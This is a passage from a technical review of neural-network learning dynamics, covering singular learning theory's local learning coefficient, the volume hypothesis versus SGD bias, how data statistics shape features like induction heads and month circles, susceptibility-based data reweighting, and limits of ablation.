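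In the two-weight network f(x) = abx with target 1, the weights with loss below ε form a thin strip along the curve ab = 1. The strip's width shrinks in proportion to √ε, so λ = 1/2. The strip is much narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), and sharpness differs about 50-fold, but the width shrinks with ε at the same rate at both points, so λ is the same. Lau and colleagues proved that no smooth, reversible change of variables can alter λ, which answers the objection about rescaling. This invariance also means that λ doesn't distinguish these two solutions, although they respond very differently to the next training step.

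### From volume to free energy

The theory's main results concern Bayesian learning, which keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights instead of a single setting. It starts with a prior distribution φ(w), for instance the one that generates a network's random starting weights. Suppose the loss L(w) is the average over n training examples of minus the log of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior distribution:

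p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) e^(−nL(w))

The posterior is the distribution of networks that would remain after generating a vast number at random and keeping each with a probability proportional to e^(−nL(w)).

To see how many survivors lie near a particular solution, note that a network whose loss is higher by much more than 1/n has almost no chance compared with the solution itself. Nearly all the survivors therefore come from the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Their total share is roughly proportional to e^(−nL) n^(−λ), where L is now the loss at the solution. Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy:

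F ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. The term nL penalizes a poor fit to the data and grows in proportion to the number of examples. The term λ log n penalizes solutions that need precisely set weights, and it grows much more slowly. A simple but inaccurate solution can therefore be the most probable when data are scarce, then become less probable than a more accurate one as data are added.

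If a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a λ 10 higher, the complex solution wins once 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, at about 9,100 examples.

| Examples | Complex solution's gain in fit, 0.01n | Its extra complexity cost, 10 log n | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69 | e^59 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 8,000 | 80 | 89.9 | 19,000 to 1 for the simple solution |
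| 9,118 | 91.2 | 91.2 | even |
| 10,000 | 100 | 92.1 | 2,700 to 1 for the complex solution |

The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. Watanabe's theory treats such switches as phase transitions, by analogy with water freezing.

The formula leaves out smaller terms, including the constant c and the prior. They matter little in this example. Even if the simple solution's region started out 22,000 times larger, the crossover would move only to about 10,200 examples. But with a few hundred examples, these terms can matter a good deal.

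### Estimating λ

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander around a solution w* and record how much the loss rises:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at w*), with β = 1/log n

The factor β reduces the influence of the data, so the weights move further from w*. With 10,000 examples, nβ is about 1,086, so an average rise in loss of 0.05 gives an estimate of 54. The weights move by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, in which each step combines a gradient from a small batch, random noise and a pull back towards w*.

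Researchers know the theoretical values for deep linear networks, and Lau and colleagues' estimates closely matched them in networks with up to 100 million weights.

The sampler's settings can distort the estimate, however. If the loss has curvature k along some direction and the pull has strength γ, that direction contributes ½ · nβk/(nβk + γ) to the estimate instead of ½. With nβ at 1,086 and γ at 100, a direction of curvature 0.1 contributes about half of what it should, and one of curvature 0.001 contributes almost nothing. A weaker pull reduces this error but lets the weights drift to another solution. Step size also matters, and *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) had to tune the sampler to keep it numerically stable, using a step size six times as large in one experiment as in another. *From Global to Local* (2025)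 compared samplers on deep linear networks and got the best estimates from those that adapt the step size for each weight.

Measuring λ during training is also difficult because the definition assumes that w* is a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. The sampler may then find lower losses nearby, which can make the estimate negative. The true value is unknown for realistic networks, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates between similar networks rather than relying heavily on any single estimate.

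### Stages in small networks

The toy model of superposition is a small network that compresses inputs with several features into fewer hidden numbers and then reconstructs them. In 2023, Chen and colleagues studied a version with six features and two hidden numbers. Each feature is represented by an arrow in the plane, and in good solutions the arrow tips form polygons. During training with SGD, the network stayed at one polygon, then moved quickly to another. In one run it went through two four-cornered arrangements before reaching a pentagon. At each move the loss fell and the estimated λ rose. Lau and colleagues compare this pattern to two staircases running in opposite directions.

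Chen and colleagues also checked the theory on the posterior itself. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and a λ of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and a λ of 8.5. The two main terms of the free energy predict a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 445 examples, and adding the constant terms moves the prediction to 601. When they sampled from the posterior, the switch came at around 600. This is good evidence that the formula, with the constant terms included, describes Bayesian learning even at modest sample sizes.

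In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stages in how a two-layer transformer with about 3 million weights learned from ordinary text. They placed the boundaries between stages where the estimated λ levelled off.

| Training step at end of stage | Change in loss | Change in estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 |
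| 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 |
| 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 |
| 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 |

Hoogland and colleagues used λ to define the stages, so they needed other evidence that the stages are real. They compared the boundaries with changes in the network's behaviour and internal structure, and with sharp turns in the path its outputs traced during training. The figures come from a single run, though transformers trained on a linear regression task also showed stages, across five seeds.

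The stage that ended at step 8,500 is hard to explain with a purely Bayesian account. Both the loss and λ fell, so the later solution had the lower free energy at any number of examples. Unless the small terms in the free energy or errors in the estimates account for this, a posterior would not have favored the earlier solution. SGD presumably passed through that solution because of where training started and how the loss sloped.

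### The extension to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards for its actions instead of from correct answers. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, January 2026) extends the theory to this setting. It replaces the loss with regret, which is how far the expected reward falls short of the best possible, and n becomes the number of action sequences. The same free-energy formula then holds under certain conditions. One is that no sequence of actions can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting point, which is true in deterministic environments but can fail when outcomes depend partly on chance.

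They tested the theory on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. The mouse typically went through three stages:

- It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. The estimated λ averaged 28.
- It headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the way. The average rose to 126.
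- It went straight to the cheese. The average rose to 329.

These averages come from 25 runs. The estimates varied a lot in the later stages, with standard deviations of 47 and 85, but the order is clear. If training had stopped in the middle stage, the mouse would have pursued the corner instead of the cheese, even though a better policy was available.

The researchers also varied how much the mouse's reward shrank with delay. When it shrank least, the middle stage came later, and in some settings it never appeared. The theory can explain this, because a delay then reduces the reward less and the mouse gains less by leaving the first stage. But this experiment changed the regret, so it shows little about whether λ itself influences learning. In the final stage, the estimated λ drifted down while the policy hardly changed, as SGD moved towards simpler ways of representing the same behaviour.

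### Does SGD behave like a posterior?

All the theorems describe posteriors, whereas a real network starts at one point and follows gradients. The free-energy formula doesn't include the number of training steps. A posterior based on a fixed dataset never changes, but a network training on the same data can pass through several plateaus. When a network groks, for example, it moves from memorising to generalising with no new examples. The analogy is closer when training uses each example only once, because the number of examples, n, then grows with the number of steps. Elliott and colleagues draw the analogy this way, and acknowledge that the exact relationship between the posterior and SGD is still an open problem.

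The best evidence that the two agree comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network on the same two-class task, stopping each as soon as it fitted the training data. They then counted how often the copies produced each pattern of labels on a set of test examples. For comparison, they estimated how often random networks that happened to fit the training data would produce the same patterns.

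The two sets of probabilities agreed well across several architectures, datasets and variants of SGD. The posterior probabilities of the patterns spanned hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found patterns from the tiny group with the highest probabilities. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalise mainly because most of the weight settings that fit the data produce simple functions, and that the optimiser makes smaller adjustments. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had already made a similar comparison and noted some signs that SGD sometimes diverges from Bayesian sampling.

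Both studies estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process, an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. This is their weak point, because real networks have finite width and could behave differently.

### Guessing weights until they fit

A more direct test is to draw random weights repeatedly until some fit the training data. The volume hypothesis is that networks found this way generalise about as well as trained ones. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that they do, but Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, showed that this result depended on a poor choice of starting weights for SGD.

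They used 16 images of handwritten 0s and 7s and collected 2,000 networks that classified all 16 correctly. Networks found by random guessing averaged 82.8% on test images. SGD averaged 83.6% with Chiang and colleagues' large starting weights, but 96.3% with standard ones. Large weights make a network's predictions very confident, so its loss is already tiny once it gets every training example right, and SGD stops with the decision boundary close to the examples. Random guessing doesn't benefit from smaller weights, because shrinking all the weights in a layer of a ReLU network leaves its classifications unchanged. In this experiment, changing the starting weights greatly changed the result of training without changing the volume of good solutions.

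Random guessing soon becomes hopeless as the number of training examples grows beyond sixteen. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate that the chance of randomly drawing a network that behaves almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model, is about one in 10^360,000,000.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) got further with a method from statistical physics. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1 and took a random walk through the possible networks that was less likely to return to combinations of training and test accuracy it had already visited often. This let them estimate how many networks have each combination, including the very rare combinations. For their basic architecture, the table compares the test accuracy of the most common kind of network that fits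 all the training data with that of networks trained by gradient descent.

| Dataset | Training examples | Random | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

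Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data accumulate. The narrowing accuracy gap between gradient descent and the random networks supports this, but part of the narrowing may simply come from both methods approaching 100%. On MNIST, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this measure the optimiser's advantage grew even as the accuracy gap shrank. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

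With much more data, the solutions that occupy the most volume may be better than those SGD finds. *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026) estimated volumes for networks on several tasks and found that, at low training loss, the states with the most volume usually generalized better than SGD-trained networks. The advantage was larger in narrower networks.

Width also matters in a case that theorists can solve, where a product of matrices is used to fill in a low-rank table from partial information. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that as the matrices get wider, random guessing eventually does no better than ignoring the data. Intuitively, the entries of a product of very wide random matrices are nearly independent, so the known entries give no information about the missing ones. Gradient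 descent from small starting weights can still find the low-rank answer. But in deep linear networks with suitably scaled random weights, guessing improves with depth until it generalises perfectly, because a product of many random matrices tends to have one dominant mode, which biases guesses toward low rank.

### What the optimiser adds

Scherlis and Belrose defend a weak version of the volume hypothesis, in which SGD ends up in different regions about as often as one would expect from the volume of starting weights that lead to each. If some functions have vastly more volume than others, even a fairly crude sampler will usually find the high-volume ones. This version doesn't require SGD to sample exactly from the posterior, which they think it probably doesn't do in real networks. Even a sampler designed to reach the posterior would take unrealistically long, and SGD doesn't spread out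 in the right proportions within a single low-loss region.

This seems to me a reasonable argument for why wildly complicated functions almost never turn up.

Volume in parameter space is much less useful for predicting which of several fairly simple functions a network will learn, because their volumes differ less and the optimiser's biases can determine the result.

Those preferences show up in experiments that change only the optimiser. *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (2018) compared SGD with Langevin dynamics, which adds equal noise in every direction and would eventually sample from the posterior. SGD found solutions with more volume around them, and these had lower test error at the same training error. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with different SGD settings. Higher learning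 rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimated λ and improved test accuracy, even though most runs reached near-zero training loss. The architecture and data were the same throughout, so the optimiser's settings must have influenced which solutions the networks reached.

SGD can also be slow to find the most voluminous solutions. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares a grokking network to a liquid that cools too fast and sets as a disordered glass. Solutions that generalise take up more volume in these networks, but gradient descent gets stuck in ones that fail to. An optimiser based on a random walk from physics removed the delay in generalising. Here volume predicts where the network would end up given enough time, but not where it spends thousands of steps before that.

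### Has anyone shown that λ causes anything?

Even if every theorem about λ is correct, critics can doubt that λ explains much about training. Gradient descent follows the slope at the current weights and has no information about the volume of a region it hasn't reached. In the two-weight network, every solution has the same λ, and the starting weights alone determine which one gradient flow reaches. Volume alone also doesn't determine how well a solution handles new data. As Pakman and colleagues point out, whether a solution generalises depends on the examples it will face later, so the fact that good solutions have more volume needs an explanation. They suggest that it arises because architectures give simple functions more volume (simplicity bias) and many real tasks have simple answers.

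A kind of solution can also occupy many regions, so the volume of one region doesn't determine the total. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that solutions which generalise well can each have a small volume and still dominate if there are enough of them. λ describes the surroundings of a single solution, so it doesn't measure how many others there are.

Defenders of the theory can reply that its predictions could have failed. The definition of λ does not guarantee that its estimate will jump when a mouse in a grid changes strategy, or that a formula will correctly place a switch at 600 examples. A network that learns by SGD also has to pass through the landscape that shapes the posterior, including its plateaus and its broad, redundant regions. On this view, λ is useful in the way temperature is in physics, because it summarises many small movements that nobody could follow one by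 one.

That is a good reason to measure λ, but most of the evidence shows only that λ changes along with what a network learns. When Lau and colleagues changed the optimiser, for instance, both λ and test accuracy changed, but the optimiser could have affected each separately. An experimenter can't adjust λ directly, because it depends on the architecture, the data, the loss function and the solution, and changing any of these can affect training in other ways.

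Wang and Murfet (2026) come closest to a causal test in *Patterning*. They reweighted training data to raise the λ of one method of classifying brackets, and this changed how many networks learned each method. But the reweighting also changed the gradients at every step, which could have caused the same shift even if λ had no effect. They describe the link between SGD and the posterior as a hypothesis. A stronger test would raise λ by the same amount in several unrelated ways, such as through the data in one experiment and the architecture in another, and check whether the proportion of networks learning each method shifted equally each time.

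## How does structure in the training data become structure in the network?

Training data can affect a network only through the gradient. A language model learns by predicting the next token, but its representation at each position also comes to hold a good deal of information that doesn't help with that prediction. Suppose a text begins "The keys to the cabinet are". Marking "keys" as plural barely helps the model predict "to", which follows "key" just as easily. The information becomes useful only later, when the model has to choose between "is" and "are".

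### Where the gradient for a feature comes from

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, split the gradient into three parts. Here, r is the representation at a given position in the text and a given layer.

- Direct learning comes from the prediction of the very next token, by way of r. In "The keys are", it rewards the model for marking "keys" as plural.
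- Pre-caching comes from later predictions, which depend on r because attention heads copy information from it. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the error at "are" rewards the model for having marked "keys" as plural several words earlier.
- Circuit sharing comes from everything that bypasses r. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to detect plurals in sentences like "The keys are", it will also detect them where they are no immediate help.

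These parts add up exactly to the full gradient. Computing the gradient a second time while treating r as a constant gives the shared part. Subtracting this from the full gradient gives the direct part for the next-token loss and the pre-cached part for the later losses.

They then trained networks without some of these parts. Blocking the gradient from later predictions to earlier positions removes pre-caching, and using separate weights for the early and late parts of a sequence removes sharing between them. In one task, a two-layer transformer read ten random tokens and then had to output the token that had most often followed "A". A good solution, like the induction circuit, needs each position to record the preceding token, even though this record doesn't help predict random tokens. Ordinary networks reached 99% accuracy, while networks without pre-caching reached 76%, with or without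 shared weights. So at least in this task, the network needs a gradient from later predictions to build the first half of a two-step circuit.

### How much each part contributes

Rofin and colleagues measured how much each part of the gradient contributed to a feature in an ordinary training run. They trained a network, located a feature in it, and repeated the run exactly. At every step of the repeated run, they calculated how far each part moved the feature towards its final form, and added up the results.

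They applied this to a transformer trained on legal moves in the board game Othello. Such networks come to represent the whole board, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each part's total contribution, in arbitrary units.

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
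| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct contribution is indistinguishable from zero, and most of the signal seems to come from sharing. This makes sense because a square that is irrelevant now may matter in another position, and the same weights track it in both. This result also helps explain why the network represents these squares less accurately. However, the figures come from a single training run, and they only divide the signal into parts. They don't show what the network would have learned if one part had been missing.

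In small language models trained on children's stories, removing pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. Grammatical features such as parts of speech remained almost intact, and direct learning contributed more to them than pre-caching did. In the middle layers, pre-caching contributed more than direct learning to a feature that tracked a token's position in the story.

Retraining a large model this way would take too much compute, so the researchers used a substitute method for Gemma 2, an open model with 2 billion weights. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They deleted each feature at one position and calculated the ratio between the effect on later predictions and the effect on the next one. Features related to code and formal structure were unusually common among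 those with the highest and lowest ratios. The ratio is measured on the finished model, so it is only indirect evidence about how the features arose.

### Burstiness and rare classes

The way gradients flow through the network explains how a feature can form, but the data determine which features reduce the loss. Researchers can test this by changing a statistic of the data without changing the network.

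Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on images of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight labelled images followed by a ninth for the network to label. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the network could copy its label from the context. It could also memorise the label, since each character had the same label throughout training. In the other sequences the characters were random, so the network usually had to rely on memorised labels.

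The researchers tested the two abilities separately. For in-context learning, they used characters that were absent from training, with arbitrary labels given in the sequence. For learning in the weights, they used familiar characters whose labels didn't appear in the sequence. More bursty training data increased in-context learning and reduced memorisation. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. So did giving characters several possible labels, or making images of the same character more varied. Some networks used the context at first but gradually shifted to memorising as training continued.

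The networks acquired both abilities only when some characters were much more common than others. In a Zipfian distribution with exponent 1, which roughly describes the words of many languages, the second most common item appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. With this distribution, networks memorised the common characters and used the context for new ones. When all characters were equally common, they hardly memorised anything, and when the distribution was more skewed than the Zipfian one, they lost in-context learning.

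Recurrent networks of the same size never learned in context from the same data, so architecture mattered as well. The data determined which of two workable strategies a transformer learned, but only because attention made both possible.

### Repetition and induction heads

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) looked for the corresponding statistics in ordinary text rather than labelled images. They described repetition with two numbers. Frequency is how often a token A returns after an earlier pair AB, and reliability is how often B follows when A returns.

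They generated text from the word-pair statistics of real English, imposed different values of the two numbers, and trained 60 two-layer transformers, one for each combination. Induction heads formed on one side of a fairly clear boundary, which the researchers fitted with

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The formula requires a reliability of about 0.37 if such returns make up 10% of tokens, and about 0.89 if they make up 1%. Reliability matters more than the number of repeated pairs. A frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1 gives as many complete repetitions as a frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9, but only the second combination produced induction heads. This is plausible under gradient descent, since a head that copies B is usually wrong when reliability is low.

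In fully artificial text, a Zipfian distribution and groups of similar words affected whether induction heads formed, but only near the boundary between forming and not forming. But when each token was independent of the one before, even very frequent and reliable repetition failed to produce induction heads by the main measure, though other measures showed partial copying. Repetition therefore seems necessary but not quite sufficient for induction heads to form.

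The timing depended on something else. In natural text, more repetition made the heads develop faster once they had started, but didn't clearly change when they started. The number of training steps before they appeared closely followed

steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C the number of tokens in each. The formula held for models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, with no significant effect of size. Doubling the batch means about 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens. For sequences of 1,024 tokens, the heads should appear after about 46 million tokens with a batch of 16 and 407 million with a batch of 512. The narrow window of a few billion tokens in the original work on induction heads may therefore reflect how those models were trained more than any fixed amount of text that the circuit requires.

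### Why the months form a circle

The statistics of the training data can also determine the shape of a representation. Language models tend to represent the months as points on a circle, in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this circle from how often words appear near each other.

Their theory covers word embeddings, simple models that give each word one fixed list of numbers. These models learn the strongest modes of a table M, whose entry for words i and j is roughly

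M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / P_i P_j)

Here P_ij is how often the two words occur close together, and P_i and P_j are how often each occurs at all. For months, the entry depends almost entirely on the gap between them, so April and May have about the same entry as October and November. Each row of the 12 × 12 table is then the row above it shifted along by one. The modes of any such table are waves. The slowest waves go through one cycle a year, and they give month m the coordinates

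cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12)

which trace out a circle. Faster waves are weaker and add ripples. For a sequence that doesn't wrap around, such as historical years, the same reasoning gives an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings and in large language models, although the proofs apply only to the embeddings. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. Musical chords, for example, produce the circle of fifths.

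When Karkada and colleagues deleted every entry that paired one month with another, the months still formed a circle in the embeddings, in the right order. This happened because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but number words such as "one" and "seven" were not.

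In the interventionist test, finding the same structure after removing a pattern from the data doesn't show that the pattern plays no part in ordinary training, because other patterns may carry the same information. For the same reason, filtering out the sentences most obviously about a subject may leave a model's representation of that subject almost intact.

### Susceptibilities

All these experiments started with a guess about which statistic mattered. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced a way to measure which statistics matter from a trained network, using susceptibilities. A susceptibility is the rate at which a measured property of a network's internal structure responds to a small change in the training data.

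Let g(w) be the property of interest and ⟨g⟩ its average over the Bayesian posterior. Now shift a small fraction h of the data towards one example. If ℓ(w) is the loss on that example, the overall loss changes from L to L + h(ℓ − L). The posterior is proportional to the prior times e^(−nβL), and differentiating the average with respect to h gives

d⟨g⟩/dh = −nβ Cov(g, ℓ − L)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Dividing by nβ gives the susceptibility:

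χ = −Cov(g, ℓ − L)

With this formula, researchers don't have to retrain the network on altered data. Instead, they sample weights near the trained solution, as in estimates of the local learning coefficient, and record how g and the loss on each example vary together. To study an attention head, they vary only that head's weights and let g be the resulting rise in loss.

Influence functions, an older tool from statistics, also estimate the effect of giving one training example more weight, usually the effect on an output such as the loss on a test example. If g is the loss on a test example, the formula above gives a Bayesian version of an influence function. The two approaches therefore differ mainly in what one chooses to measure, and Wang and Murfet describe them as closely related.

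Some evidence suggests that susceptibilities pick up real structure. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, and found 510 interpretable clusters. About half matched features from sparse autoencoders, which use a model's activity rather than its response to data.

### Solving for the data

Wang and Murfet's "patterning" runs the calculation backwards. Put the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each structure and a column for each training example or token. If dh lists small changes in the weight given to each example, the structures change by

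dμ = χ dh

To steer training, choose the change in structure dμ and solve for dh. There are usually far more examples than structures, so many answers would work, and the method takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. Like the bird table, χ splits into modes, each of which here pairs a data pattern v with a structural pattern u at a strength s. The solution is

dh = Σ (1/s)(u · dμ) v

where the sum runs over the modes. To move a structural pattern by 1 through a mode of strength 2, the data must move by 0.5 along the paired pattern. Through a mode of strength 0.1, it must move by 10. The equation is accurate only for small changes, so weakly coupled structures are hard to control even in theory. Changes that have no component along any of the modes are impossible.

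### Growing and suppressing a circuit

The first experiment used a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights, 16 attention heads and no MLPs. In its susceptibility matrix, the second-strongest mode linked repeated word pairs to the induction circuit. The formula therefore implies that reweighting tokens according to their scores on this mode would strengthen or weaken the circuit.

Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on the tokens with the most negative scores by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens with positive scores kept their normal weight, and tokens in between got an intermediate weight. They trained four networks from scratch in each condition.

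Induction heads almost entirely failed to form with a multiplier of 0. They formed sooner and attended more strongly to the right token with a multiplier of 2 or 4. The unmodified networks typically ended with one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three. Removing the chosen tokens had side effects on how heads responded to numbers and parts of words, and the unmodified networks had the lowest loss on ordinary text.

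This is clear evidence that the chosen tokens drive the formation of the circuit. But the experiments by Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a simple rule, such as removing repeated word pairs, would have had much the same effect without any susceptibilities. Measuring the susceptibilities also took about 500 times as much compute as training the network. The measurements came from a network that already had the circuit, so anyone using this version of the method to prevent a structure would first have to let it form.

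### Choosing between two rules for brackets

In the second experiment, the right data would have been harder to guess. A small transformer had to decide whether a string of brackets was properly nested, like (()()). Wang and Murfet used a dataset that left out strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but aren't properly nested. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Testing the network on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned. It scores close to 1 if it checks nesting, because it rejects them, and close to 0 if it counts, because it accepts them.

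The aim was to favour one rule by lowering its local learning coefficient relative to the other's. Here χ has only two rows, one for nesting and one for counting. If the rows are uncorrelated and equally large, the best way to favour nesting is to give each example extra weight in proportion to

χ_count − χ_nest

The researchers measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 examples in 30 trained networks, then compared the three networks that most clearly checked nesting with the three that most clearly counted. Two kinds of invalid string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are valid except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two extra brackets of one kind, and closing brackets are ahead for more of the string than opening brackets are. The susceptibilities implied that adding almost nested strings to the training data would raise the coefficient of the nesting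 solution, while adding almost equal strings would raise the coefficient of the counting solution.

Wang and Murfet generated about 18,000 strings of the first kind and 19,000 of the second. They made two new training sets by replacing randomly chosen invalid strings with several copies of each generated string, and trained 100 networks on each set. Both rules still fitted every example.

| Training set | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings | Change in the local learning coefficient |
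|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | – |
| With more "almost nested" strings | 0.004 | Rose for nesting, barely changed for counting |
| With more "almost equal" strings | 0.497 | Fell for both, much more for nesting |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count. The "almost equal" strings moved the average towards nesting, as intended, but they did so by making the nesting solution simpler, when they were supposed to make the counting solution more complex. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for the linear approximation to hold.

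The strings suggest a more direct explanation. An "almost nested" string obeys the nesting rule until its last two brackets, so the easiest way to reject it may be to compare the totals. An "almost equal" string usually breaks the nesting rule well before the end, so a network can easily reject it by detecting early closing brackets. The gradients alone would then account for the results, including the unexpected one.

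Either way, the experiment shows that examples on which two rules agree can determine which rule a network learns. The effect on the "almost nested" set was also very large, given that less than a fifth of the data changed. It is unknown whether the method would work as well in a large language model, where researchers rarely have a list of the competing solutions, let alone trained models that use each one.

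### Do networks converge because they share data?

If the statistics of the training data shape representations, networks that learn from similar data should end up with similar representations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a stronger hypothesis, the Platonic representation hypothesis, that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even when one model learns from images and another from text.

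The evidence comes from showing many images to one model and their captions to another, then comparing the two sets of representations. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), measures how closely the similarities between all the items match across the two models. Another, mutual nearest neighbours, counts how many of each item's ten closest neighbours are the same in both models.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger models can look more alike by chance. For a fixed number of items, the CKA similarity score of two unrelated representations rises as they get wider. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from, with 144 for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

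To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, repeated the comparison many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. Before the correction, CKA scores had a correlation of 0.86 with how capable the language model was. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for nearest-neighbour similarity stayed at about 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely in which items were near each other, but not in how far apart the items were.

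So whether networks converge depends on what one compares. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that one kind of measure compares which items are neighbours and the other compares degrees of similarity, so the two differ in more than scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes four studies that used different criteria and reached conflicting conclusions about the same models.

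Gröger and colleagues leave open why neighbours would converge when distances don't, but the theory of the months suggests one possibility. If C(d) is the entry in the table for two months d apart, the squared distance between their embeddings is 2(C(0) − C(d)). In any collection of text where C falls as the gap grows, April's nearest neighbours are March and May. But the distances depend on how quickly C falls, which may differ between a newspaper archive and a collection of novels. Each month could therefore have the same neighbours in models trained on either collection, but at different distances.

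This remains a conjecture for images and captions. The comparisons used existing models that differed in architecture, size and training objective as well as data, so they can't isolate the effect of the data. A direct test would be to train the same architecture on several datasets whose statistics overlap to different degrees, and check whether agreement between the networks increases with the overlap.

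## Does what a network has already learned cause what it learns next?

Partway through training, a network already contains features and circuits, and the next gradient depends on them. In the two-weight network, for example, b learns slowly until a is large. Similarly, one circuit could speed up the learning of another. It could also slow the learning of others by removing most of the error they would learn from.

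### What switching off a component can't show

Ablation means switching off a component in a finished model, as Olsson and colleagues did with induction heads. It is only weak evidence about how a network learns. A component may form early, lose its purpose, and still be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does damage. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, compare such a component to the human tailbone. Even if the finished model needs the component, a network trained without it might have learned to do the same job another way.

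Ablation can also make a useful component look useless. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a small transformer with eight attention heads in its second layer on a task that requires induction. Removing any one of these heads except the strongest had almost no effect, and removing the strongest only lowered accuracy to about 98%. The strongest head also reached about 98% with the other seven switched off, so the network could do the task with either the strongest head or the other seven. The researchers then trained new networks with only one second-layer head active from the start. Each head could learn the task alone, but it took longer. The additional heads had made learning faster, which ablating the trained network would not have revealed.

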